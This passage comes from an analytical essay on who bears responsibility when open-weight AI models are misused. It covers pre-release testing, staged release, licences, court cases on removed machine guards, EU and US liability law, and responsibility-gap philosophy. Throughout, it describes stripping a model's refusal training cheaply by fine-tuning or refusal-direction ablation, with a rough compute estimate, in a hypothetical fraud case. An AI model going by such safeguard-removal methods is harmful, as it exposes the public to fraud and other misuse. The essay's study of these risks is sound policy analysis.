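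Even so, a developer learns far more from this kind of test than from counting refusals. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Few developers could match OpenAI's budget, but cost is a poor excuse for not testing at all. Strangers can remove a model's refusals in minutes, so a company that can train a capable model can also remove them and test the result. The test protects people only if the company will withhold the weights when the result is bad.

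### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a few people access, watches what they do, gradually widens access and publishes the weights last. Z.AI followed this order when it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Until the weights are out, the developer can still change the model or withdraw it.

As one stage before releasing the weights, a developer could let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using such a service as a trial would usually want to leave customers' training data unrestricted, to see more realistic misuse. If customers started training the model to stop refusing requests for scam messages, the developer would find out while it could still stop them.

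The absence of misuse during a limited trial is weak evidence that a model is safe. Vetted security firms are unlikely to commit fraud, and a fraudster who expects the weights in two weeks has good reason to wait. Staged release is more useful for finding technical faults and giving defenders time to prepare.

Researchers have also looked for options between hosting a model and publishing it. A developer could give users most of the model and keep the remaining layers on its own server, so that nobody else had a complete copy. But Casper and colleagues warn that attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and that sending data between the user and the server slows the model down. Another idea is to publish an encrypted model that works only with the developer's cooperation. Existing systems can handle tens of millions of parameters, but even a small language model today usually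 has billions.

### Licences, use policies and safety documentation

Nearly all popular open-weight models come with a model card, a document that describes the model and how to use it. Chae and colleagues found one for 498 of the 500 models they examined, and about three-quarters of the 500 had cards with specific fields for safety. But the safety information is often only a warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no description of how the model was tested or when its safeguards fail.

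A business can't do much with such a warning. If the developer wrote in the card that ordinary fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals in its own tests, the insurance company would know to test the refusals again before publishing its version. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list the earlier models a model derives from, the source of its safety training and its results in safety tests.

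Licences often undermine the policies that developers publish. About 61 per cent of the models had permissive open-source licences, which generally allow use for any purpose and leave little room for a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under a permissive licence, and the model cards don't mention the policy. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that appear only behind a link. A developer that wants its restrictions to be binding should put them in the licence, as Meta does with Llama.

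In 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and the code-hosting company GitHub held a workshop on precautions for open models. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, lists fifteen measures and assigns them to developers, modifiers, hosts and application builders. It warns that licences restricting harmful use may have little effect because they are hard to enforce. Even a well-drafted licence depends on somebody noticing a breach. The paper also distinguishes reckless use from deliberate misuse, and a clear policy or an honest model card can reduce only reckless use.

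Some developers publish filters with their weights. Tse and colleagues accept that anyone can switch these filters off, but argue that they prevent accidents, deter unskilled users and give application builders a starting point.

### A proposed standard of care

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues try to turn these precautions into a standard for the most capable open-weight models. They call testing a model after hostile fine-tuning a "necessary step" before release. They say the developer should judge the model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced modifier could make from it, and should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

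The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model, but only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the original, for copies stripped of their safety training, and for maliciously fine-tuned copies. The developer of a yellow-zone model should stage or restrict access and take further precautions. The developer should suspend the release of a red-zone model, which is one that crosses a defined limit in an area such as biological weapons or hacking.

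The framework's most useful idea is to judge whether a model is in the green zone by the copy without safety training, because a developer then can't pass by showing that the published version refuses harmful requests. The framework is vaguer about where the limits lie. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh the model's capability, its likely users and settings, and society's ability to cope with the harm in one overall judgment, but they don't say how much lower the threshold for open weights should be. Two careful companies could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a company eager to publish could persuade itself that its model was in the green zone.

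They offer GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access. But the order in which people get access doesn't show how dangerous a copy would be without its safety training, and Anthropic's later tests cast doubt on whether GLM-5.3 belonged in the green zone when Z.AI published the weights.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets limits based on how much a model would contribute to a potentially catastrophic scenario. It commits Meta to act if a model reaches the critical limit and the company cannot mitigate the risk. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that, for an open model, this means withholding the weights.

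The rule's strictness depends on what Meta accepts as a mitigation. Refusal training supported by monitoring may be enough for a hosted model, but refusal training can't be enough for open weights. Meta says its standards apply to both open and hosted models. That is reasonable if the company asks in each case which safeguards will still work after release. If it gives refusal training the same credit in both cases, it will underestimate the danger of publishing the weights.

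Both standards also focus on disasters, although Tse and colleagues include large-scale manipulation among their concerns. A developer could follow both and never test whether its model was good at defrauding pensioners once its safety training was removed.

### When every precaution fails

Suppose the developer in the pensioner's case did test for fraud and took every other precaution. It filtered the training data where it could, gave partners early access, and published a clear policy with an honest account of the model's weaknesses. A stranger still removed the model's safety training, and the pensioner lost her savings.

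The developer can argue that it did everything possible. No known method makes refusals permanent, and it seems unfair to blame anyone for failing to do something nobody knows how to do. People don't blame a skilled surgeon when a patient dies of a complication no surgeon could have prevented. Blaming the developer anyway would also weaken the incentive to be careful, because a company that spent millions on precautions would be judged no better than one that spent nothing.

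A developer that has taken every precaution available for a public release could still have kept the weights private. Similarly, a man who puts on a fireworks display during a drought might soak the field, clear the dry grass and hire a fire crew, and a spark could still burn down a neighbour's barn. If a fire remained likely despite these precautions, the neighbour can fairly say that he should have cancelled the display. The comparison with the surgeon also fails, because the patient agreed to the operation and hoped to benefit from it, whereas nobody asked the pensioner to accept the risk of the release.

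Yet the developer isn't blameworthy just because it could have held back. Every driver who injures someone could have stayed at home. If the man had held the same display, with the same precautions, on a damp evening and a freak gust had carried a spark to the barn, few people would say that he should have cancelled. Those precautions would have left less danger on a damp evening, compared with what the display was worth.

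A developer's precautions should be judged by how much they reduce the danger, not by how much they cost or how closely they match what competitors do. If the best available safeguard can be removed for $100, using it makes the public only slightly safer. If nobody can fix that weakness, developers have reason to release only models whose risks would be tolerable with their safety training removed.

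Whether the developer is to blame for the pensioner's loss then depends largely on the results of its fraud test. If the stripped copy was no better at fraud than the thousands already available, the release added little danger, and a developer with good reasons to publish did nothing wrong. If the copy was far better at calming a suspicious victim, the developer knew that its precautions would not protect people like her. The developer would then be to blame for publishing unless the benefits justified the risk, and its care over everything else would only reduce that blame.

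The test might also have missed an ability that someone later brought out by modifying the model. If the developer had tried hard to find the worst case, it could argue that it didn't know about the ability and couldn't reasonably have known. A developer that had tested only the published version couldn't make that argument, because it knew that strangers would remove the safety training and chose not to test what the model could do without it.

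## What the law says about harm from a modified model

A developer may be to blame for publishing a model and still not legally owe the pensioner anything. Some proposed rules would make even a careful developer pay for certain harms. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), few precedents show who must pay when an AI agent does harm, or how careful its developer has to be.

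The pensioner's claim against the developer would probably fail regardless of the modifier's role, because she lost money but suffered no physical injury. American courts usually reject negligence and product liability claims for purely financial loss against a company the claimant never dealt with. A hospital patient would not face this obstacle if a criminal used the same stripped copy to shut down the hospital's equipment and the patient was hurt.

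A court would have to decide whether the developer is liable for harm from a model that someone else altered. The closest precedents concern machines whose owners removed or damaged the safety guards.

### Machines without their guards

In 1971 a plastic moulding machine closed on the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had been working as a machine operator for about three weeks. Reed-Prentice, the manufacturer, had fitted a gate that stopped the machine from running while anyone could reach inside. Robinson's employer wanted to mould beads onto a continuous cord, which the gate made impossible, so the employer cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. Reed-Prentice's representatives had seen the same hole in the employer's other machines before the company sold the employer this one.

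In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals overturned a jury verdict that put 40 per cent of the liability on the manufacturer, Reed-Prentice. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable, in negligence or strict product liability, when somebody later makes a substantial change to a product and the change causes the injury. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect even if nobody proves it was careless. A manufacturer was not responsible for a change that destroyed a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

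This precedent strongly favors the developer in the pensioner's case. The stranger who removed the model's refusals deliberately destroyed a safety feature, as Robinson's employer did. On this reasoning, it wouldn't matter that the developer knew somebody would remove them.

But the rule protects a maker only if its product was safe when it was sold or released, and the judges stressed that an intact gate would have made Robinson's accident impossible. Refusal training is much less reliable than that gate, as Anthropic's tests of the unaltered GLM-5.3 showed. If the fraudster could have got his letters from the original model with a simple trick, the modification did not cause the loss, and the developer would have to defend its own design.

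Judge Fuchsberg, dissenting in Robinson's case, thought a jury could find Reed-Prentice negligent for handing over a machine that it knew the buyer would make dangerous, when $200 hand controls would have solved the problem on a $28,000 machine. His argument is less useful to the pensioner because the developer did not know who would remove its model's safety training and had no cheap fix to offer, so its only option was to keep the weights private.

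Pablo Lopez had a better case than Robinson. In 1975 a large roll of paper fell from his forklift and paralysed him. His employer had taken off the forklift's overhead guard, which the manufacturer had designed to be removable. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1985), the New York Appellate Division ruled that a jury should hear the claim because the guard came off easily and the forklift was more versatile without it. The New York Court of Appeals agreed in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), citing evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift so that people could use it without the guard. Neither court decided whether the manufacturer was liable.

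A filter that a developer publishes alongside its weights is much like Lopez's guard, since users can leave it off. Refusal training is harder to classify. It is part of the model, as the gate was part of Robinson's machine, and a modifier has to destroy it to remove it. But that can be done in minutes, and security researchers may find the modified model more versatile.

The pensioner could add that the developer published the weights so that people could change them. The developer could answer that it wanted people to adapt the model to their own language or profession, and never meant anyone to use it without refusals. That answer is weaker if the developer itself also published a base model without refusal training.

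A later New York case is a useful analogy for models whose refusals weaken by accident. A farmer owned a machine for digging post holes, with a plastic shield over a rotating part. The shield broke after a few years of use, and he eventually removed it without replacing it, although a new one cost $40. A family friend borrowed the machine, and the friend's 16-year-old stepdaughter lost an arm in it.

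In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), the New York Court of Appeals upheld a jury verdict that awarded the plaintiff about $8.8 million and put roughly two-thirds of the liability on the companies that made, distributed and sold a digger whose shield had been removed. The companies could not use the shield's removal as a defense if the shield was badly designed to begin with. There was evidence that the manufacturer knew the shield could hit the ground but had never tested whether it would survive the impact.

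The insurance company that weakens a model's refusals by training it to write clear letters is in a similar position to the farmer, because it used the product for its intended purpose and the safety feature failed. A developer that never tested its refusals after ordinary fine-tuning would resemble the manufacturer that never tested its shield. The decision helps the victim of a deliberate removal less, because the judges said they were not departing from the rule in Robinson's case.

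In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a maker protected by that rule from liability for its design can still be liable for failing to warn people about the danger of a modification. Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who had been in his job for a week, lost his hand and lower forearm in 1993 in a meat grinder whose guard his employer had removed. The grinder's manufacturer, Hobart, had begun putting warnings on new machines in 1962, shortly after it sold this one, and later learned that customers were removing guards.

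A federal appeals court then ruled against Hobart, reasoning that even if the danger was obvious, a warning could have told Liriano that guards existed. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, object that the court let the jury assume a warning would have worked, although Liriano could not read English. Bowbeer was a lawyer at 3M, a manufacturer with an interest in the question, but the objection is a good one. The jury put only 5 per cent of the liability on Hobart and 95 per cent on the employer. A second jury then assigned a third of the responsibility to Liriano himself.

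A warning in the model card would have helped the pensioner even less. She would never have seen it, and it would not have deterred the modifier or the fraudster, who wanted what it warned about. Someone defrauded with the insurance company's version would have a stronger claim, because an honest business that read a clear warning would probably have tested the model's refusals before publishing it.

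### Crimes by other people

Robinson's employer was reckless about safety but did not mean to hurt him, whereas the fraudster meant to take the pensioner's money. American law has separate rules for harm that happens through someone else's crime. Judges often look for these rules in the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of case law. Under section 302B of the second Restatement, which Judge Fuchsberg cited, a person can be negligent for creating an unreasonable risk that someone else will commit a crime. Under section 449, if the danger of that crime is part of what made the person's act negligent, the crime does not prevent them from being held liable.

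These rules favour the pensioner more than the decision in Robinson's case does. Fraud is one of the risks of publishing a capable model, so under section 449 a negligent developer would not escape liability because the fraudster committed a crime. But she would first have to show that the release was negligent, which means weighing the risk against the benefits of publishing, and that the developer owed a duty to people like her.

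Courts have been wary of imposing such duties. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people shot with illegally obtained handguns argued that the manufacturers should have marketed and distributed their guns more carefully. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed the victims no such duty. It was concerned about the very large number of possible claimants and the distance between a manufacturer and a shooting, but it suggested that the answer might differ if a manufacturer could realistically have prevented the wrong. A developer of open-weight models can prevent misuse of its weights by not publishing them, but it can do little after release. Whether it had a duty may therefore depend on whether a court considers its ability to prevent misuse at the time of the release or at the time of the fraud.

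Helping a criminal on purpose is a more serious accusation than negligence, and harder to prove. Mexico sued American gun manufacturers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold guns to traffickers. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* in June 2025. The court explained that a supplier aids a crime only if it takes part in the crime and wants it to succeed. A supplier does not meet that standard just by knowing that some customers will break the law and doing little to stop them.

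Mexico also complained that the manufacturers made guns with serial numbers that criminals could easily remove. The judges ruled that failing to improve the design did not make the manufacturers participants in the crimes. A developer whose model's refusals are easy to remove could make the same argument. An uploader who advertises a stripped model for attacking computer systems faces more legal risk, because the advertisement is evidence that he wants customers to use it that way.

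The ruling does not protect developers from ordinary negligence claims. Mexico had to prove that the manufacturers aided crimes because a 2005 federal law blocks most other lawsuits against gun makers over criminal misuse. That law covers guns and ammunition, not software.

### Whether weights are a product

Strict product liability applies only to products. American courts developed it for physical goods sold by businesses and have been reluctant to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms they had identified using a reference book and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product.

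In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned faults in its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

Published weights have something in common with both the book and the app. Like the app, they are a file that people run, and how easily somebody can remove the refusals looks like a design feature. But the fraudster used the model to produce words, so a court that concentrated on the forged letters might treat the claim like the one about the mushroom book. It is also uncertain how the rules apply to something a company gives away, although a business that hands out free samples can be liable for them. A claim in negligence avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on whether the weights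 are a product.

State legislatures could settle the question by statute. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a bill that any American state could adopt, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). It would treat the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer would escape liability if it proved that somebody else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. A change would not count as substantial if the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable" it.

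For open-weight models, that clause would reverse the result in Robinson's case. Every developer now knows that publishing weights enables people to remove refusals, so none could use the removal as a defence. The victim would still have to show that the model was defective. The court would consider, among other factors, whether the model's refusals were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning, and following the state of the art would not always be enough. Since no known method stops a determined modifier from removing refusals, this factor would weigh against almost every open release, even one by a careful developer.

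### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, defines software as a product and applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, so claims about it would fall under the older 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

The new directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That protects a student who shares a model as a hobby. A company doesn't qualify merely by charging nothing, because under the directive a business can supply a free product commercially. Moonshot, which also offers its open-weight models as a service, would probably have to follow the directive when it publishes a new model. Meta would have an additional problem, because the conditions in its Llama licence make it doubtful that the model is open-source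 software.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the altered version. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

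The condition about foresight could work against careful developers. If a developer predicts in its risk assessment that people will remove the refusals, the removal may not count as a substantial modification, and the developer could remain the only manufacturer. A developer that overlooked the possibility might avoid this outcome, but a court could well treat the poor assessment as evidence against it.

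The directive also treats a modification as within the maker's control if the maker authorised or consented to it. If a developer publishes a future model under a licence as permissive as GLM-5.3's, a victim could argue that the developer consented to the removal of the model's refusals. The developer would reply that general permission to modify a model is not consent to make it dangerous. Courts have not yet decided this question, because the directive does not apply until after 9 December.

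If the developer wins that argument, the modifier replaces the developer as manufacturer only if he supplies the modified copy commercially. A stranger who uploads it for free, as in the pensioner's case, probably isn't supplying it commercially. The developer could then argue that the model had no defect when it was published, and the victim would have no other manufacturer to sue.

The maker of a defective product is no less liable to the victim when someone else's act also contributed to the harm, so the fraudster's crime would not reduce what a liable developer had to pay. But the victim would first have to prove that the original model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this defect caused the damage.

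The pensioner could not recover her savings under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. If the fraud left her with depression that a doctor had diagnosed, she could claim for that. The hospital patient could claim for the injury.

For other losses, Europeans depend mainly on national laws, which usually require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again.

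### The AI Act and the one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act regulates developers but does not provide for compensating victims. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to inform the businesses that build on them. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still respect copyright and summarise their training data.

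The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

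Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version and takes on some of these duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a working test, the Commission proposed asking whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

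Removing a model's refusals uses far less than that. Engineers estimate the computation needed for training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. Meta trained Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens:

original training = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

one-third threshold ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ calculations

Suppose a modifier fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests. If each example has 500 tokens and the modifier goes through the whole set three times, the model processes 1.5 million tokens:

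fine-tuning = 6 × 70 billion × 1.5 million ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁷ calculations

The threshold is more than three million times the computation this fine-tuning requires. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second could in theory finish the fine-tuning in about ten minutes, but would need about 67 years to reach the threshold. Refusal-direction ablation falls even further below the threshold because it involves no retraining.

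The one-third threshold is reasonable for further training, because a company that uses that much of the original computation has probably given the model new abilities. It is a poor guide to the removal of safeguards, which can make a model much more dangerous with almost no computation. The Commission offered the threshold only as an indication, so a regulator could still argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk. But a modifier who relied on the threshold would conclude that they had no duties, and the regulator would have trouble finding an anonymous uploader.

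### From SB 1047 to the bills of 2026

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

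The duty required the original developer to consider the risks of versions that other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals for $200 would have fallen far below that limit, so the developer's duty would still have covered the modified copy.

The bill was narrow in other ways. It applied only to very large models, and the pensioner's loss was far too small to count as critical harm. The state's attorney general would have enforced the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

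By the end of 2026, members of Congress had several proposals of their own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. One provision would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

It is unclear whether "unintended" would cover the actions of a stripped model that follows a criminal's instructions. When the model forges a letter from a bank, it does what the fraudster intended but not what the developer intended. If the user's intention counts, the developer would be liable for a model that broke into a company's systems by mistake, but not for one that did so on a criminal's orders. If the developer's intention counts, the developer could be liable for both. Extending the law to later fine-tuned versions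 of a model would not resolve this, because it would settle which models the law covers but not which of their actions.

The other liability proposals raise similar problems. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill is meant to clarify developers' liability when their agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) cause harm. If a fraudster downloads a model and runs it as an agent, the developer will argue that the agent is the fraudster's.

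Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. Both the operators and the developers of the agents could face criminal charges and civil claims (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Such a law might help the hospital patient if the criminal had used an agent to break in, but it would not help the pensioner, because the fraudster deceived her without hacking anything.

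For open-weight models, rules that apply before release may matter more than the right to sue afterwards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI draft and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also give the government power to block dangerous models. Since nobody can recall published weights, the regulator would have to judge a model's danger correctly before its release.

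### Strict liability for developers who give their weights away

A legislature could also make developers strictly liable, so that they paid for the harm their models caused even if they had done nothing wrong. This would avoid most arguments about whether a developer was careful or could have foreseen the harm. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this with the rule in many places that a tiger's owner pays for the injuries it causes, whatever precautions the owner took.

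American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Without new legislation, they would probably not extend it to the release of a model. Under the third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Blasting can injure a neighbour even when everyone takes care, but the pensioner would have kept her savings if the fraudster had obeyed the law. The test does fit a model that might cause a disaster without anyone misusing it.

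The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model bill for the states, would declare the development and release of the most capable models abnormally dangerous. A developer that published weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused within five years of release by the model or any model derived from it, including a copy with its safety training removed.

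The bill would generally exempt hosts and users from liability, along with modifiers who were not themselves developers of frontier models. Other laws would still apply to them. Victims of a catastrophe could therefore use the bill to sue the company that published the weights, but not the person who removed the safeguards. This makes sense if the aim is to find a defendant who can pay, but it is harder to defend as a judgment about who behaved worst.

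The pensioner would again get nothing, because the bill covers only catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage in a year. Even if a court counted stolen savings as property damage and added the losses together, more than 20,000 victims would each have to lose $50,000 to pass the $1 billion threshold.

In a commentary on SB 1047, the research organisation LawAI argued that strict liability gives developers a reason to make their systems safe, rather than merely do enough that California's attorney general could not prove a breach. LawAI considered the threat to innovation the strongest objection, but replied that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. A developer whose model does more good than harm should be able to afford that.

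This reply works better for hosted models than for open weights. Suppose a model would be worth $40 million to its users and cause $10 million of harm to other people. A developer that hosts the model and charges users $15 million can compensate every victim and have $5 million left towards its costs. A developer that gives the weights away might earn only $2 million from publicity and related business. If it had to pay for the harm, it would lose $8 million, so it would not release the model, even though the release would do $30 million more good than harm.

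| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | 40 | 40 |
| Harm to other people | 10 | 10 |
| Developer's income | 15 | 2 |
| Developer's income after paying for the harm | 5 | −8 |

The developer of an open-weight model also can't watch for dangerous customers and charge them more or turn them away, as an insurer would. Strict liability would therefore put more pressure on open-weight developers than on hosted ones, even if their models did equal harm. The judges in Robinson's case had a similar worry that holding a manufacturer responsible for every foreseeable alteration would amount to "absolute liability" for all injuries involving its products.

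However, the developer chose a release method that prevents it from monitoring or charging users. It could have hosted the model instead, or charged large businesses for a licence and used the income to buy insurance. The table also assumes that a hosted model would do as much harm as an open one, but it would probably do less, mainly because the company could stop some criminals from using it. If the open release caused $50 million of harm, the harm would outweigh the benefits, and a rule that discouraged the release would be working as intended.

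Strict liability also works only against developers on whom courts can enforce a judgment. The model bill would apply whenever a state resident was harmed, wherever the developer was based. But a state court would struggle to collect damages from a company in Beijing with no American assets, so the threat of liability would fall most heavily on American developers.

If a release does far more good than harm, a fund could compensate its victims without discouraging the developer from publishing. A legislature could finance it with a levy on businesses that profit from open-weight models, such as cloud companies and chipmakers. The fund could also cover financial losses, which would finally give the pensioner a way to claim compensation. But a developer that contributed nothing to the fund would have no financial reason to take care, so the legislature would still need to make careless developers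 pay.

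## Whether the loss of control leaves nobody responsible

A compensation fund could repay the pensioner without anyone deciding who was to blame for her loss. Some philosophers argue that when learning machines do harm, there is often nobody to blame, a problem known as a responsibility gap. If that is true of models stripped of their safety training, the developer could argue that its loss of control left such a gap.

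### The argument for a responsibility gap

People usually divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its user. Matthias explained in *The responsibility gap* (2004) how an operating manual settles the division. Someone who uses a machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results, but the maker is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as described. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns down their house in ordinary use, but the maker is responsible if it explodes.

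Matthias thought that machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this arrangement. He imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in response to its users. Matthias argued that responsibility requires control and knowledge of the relevant facts, and that programmers have gradually lost both. A programmer who writes every line of code can inspect and correct it, but the maker of a neural network can only test it from outside, and a network that keeps learning in use learns partly by making mistakes.

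Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argued that its programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, or if it had learned to make choices they could not predict. The more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. Nobody can punish the aircraft either, since punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer.

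Together, Matthias and Sparrow supply an argument with four premises:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers of a learning machine can neither control nor foresee what it does in use.
3. The people who use the machine are in much the same position.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.

If all four are true, nobody is to blame. Sparrow concluded from this that armies should not use such weapons, because they owe it to their enemies to ensure that somebody can answer for each death. He did not intend the argument as a defence for arms makers, and a developer that used it as one would invite a similar reply. If publishing the weights leaves nobody responsible for the harm, that is a reason to keep them private. This reply is weaker outside war, where people accept some accidents that are nobody's fault.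 Still, a developer can't assume that a responsibility gap would justify releasing the weights.

### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) use the term "culpability gap" for the problem of having nobody to blame, and distinguish it from three other problems.

A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their own actions to one another, as when a doctor can't give a patient the reasons for an AI system's diagnosis. A public accountability gap exists when citizens can't get an explanation of an official decision, perhaps because a private contractor built the software used to make it. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use AI don't recognise their duty to prevent future harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil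 it.

Open weights could contribute to any of these problems. Suppose a council refuses a man housing benefit on the advice of a model that a contractor downloaded after several strangers had altered it. The council can't explain the decision to him, and the contractor's engineers can't explain their own system to each other because they don't know what the strangers changed. The developer's staff and the host's staff may each think that safety after release is the other's job. But people are usually to blame for overlooking a duty they should have recognised, so an active responsibility gap often leaves someone to blame.

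Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that there was sometimes nobody to blame long before learning machines existed. In a large bureaucracy, a bad decision may result from the small contributions of many officials, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly avoid blame will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

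### What open weights change

Publishing the weights seems at first to strengthen the argument that nobody is responsible. Matthias's lift manufacturer could send an engineer to the building, but the developer of an open-weight model can't find the fraudster's copy or switch it off.

But the lift manufacturer lost control because a lift has to keep learning in order to do its job well. Matthias argued that society can't manage without such machines, and that a manufacturer might have no safer system to offer. The developer in the pensioner's case chose to give up control, even though it could have hosted the same model more safely and kept the weights private.

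The premise about foresight is also weaker. Matthias dismissed statistical predictions because knowing how 97 per cent of lifts perform does not rule out errors. That may excuse a manufacturer when one lift fails, but not someone who knows that a product will regularly help criminals. Sparrow complained that when an army uses anti-personnel mines, nobody takes responsibility for who gets killed. That is true of which person dies, but whoever buried the mine chose to endanger everyone who might walk there.

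An open-weight model also differs from the lift in that its weights stay the same until somebody alters them. In the pensioner's case, one person removed the refusals on purpose and another told the stripped copy to write to her. Nobody in Matthias's example wanted the executive to miss his meeting, so the comparison with a stripped model is closest when nobody intended the harm.

### Whether responsibility follows control

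In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, divides responsibility according to what each party controls. One company controls most of what happens to a hosted model, but publishing the weights, as he puts it, "unbundles" that control. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. The host controls what it tells people about a model's origin, and anyone who builds a product with the model controls which data and tools it can reach. Users control whether they deliberately misuse it.

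Buytaert wants each of them to answer for the choices they controlled. He compares this with drunk driving. The law sets alcohol limits for drivers, and in many American states a bar can also be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm.

The bar is responsible because it controlled the serving, even though it has no control over the customer's car. Buytaert's principle therefore can't mean that people answer only for what they control at the moment of the harm. If it did, anyone could end a duty by giving up control. A childminder could leave a toddler beside a busy road, walk away, and not be responsible for what happened next because she no longer had control.

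Giving up control sometimes ends a duty. A childminder can go home once the toddler's father arrives, because he can look after the child and has agreed to. If she hands the child to a passing stranger, she gives up just as much control but still has to explain herself. A duty passes to another person only if that person is fit to take it on and knows what it involves; otherwise, giving up control needs its own justification.

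A hospital that downloads a model, reads its documentation and tests it has, like the father, taken over the duty to use its copy safely. The fraudster has just as much control over his copy, but he clearly hasn't taken over a duty to protect pensioners. The developer therefore still has to justify letting people like him have the weights, and the good that other users do may be enough.

Buytaert accepts part of this. He writes that release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control, but he says so only about models that would make mass deaths or comparable harm much easier, and expressly excludes fraud. He would let a government block such a release only if doing so would meaningfully reduce the danger. This limit on government bans is sensible. He still expects developers to answer for their testing and release decisions when the possible harm is smaller.

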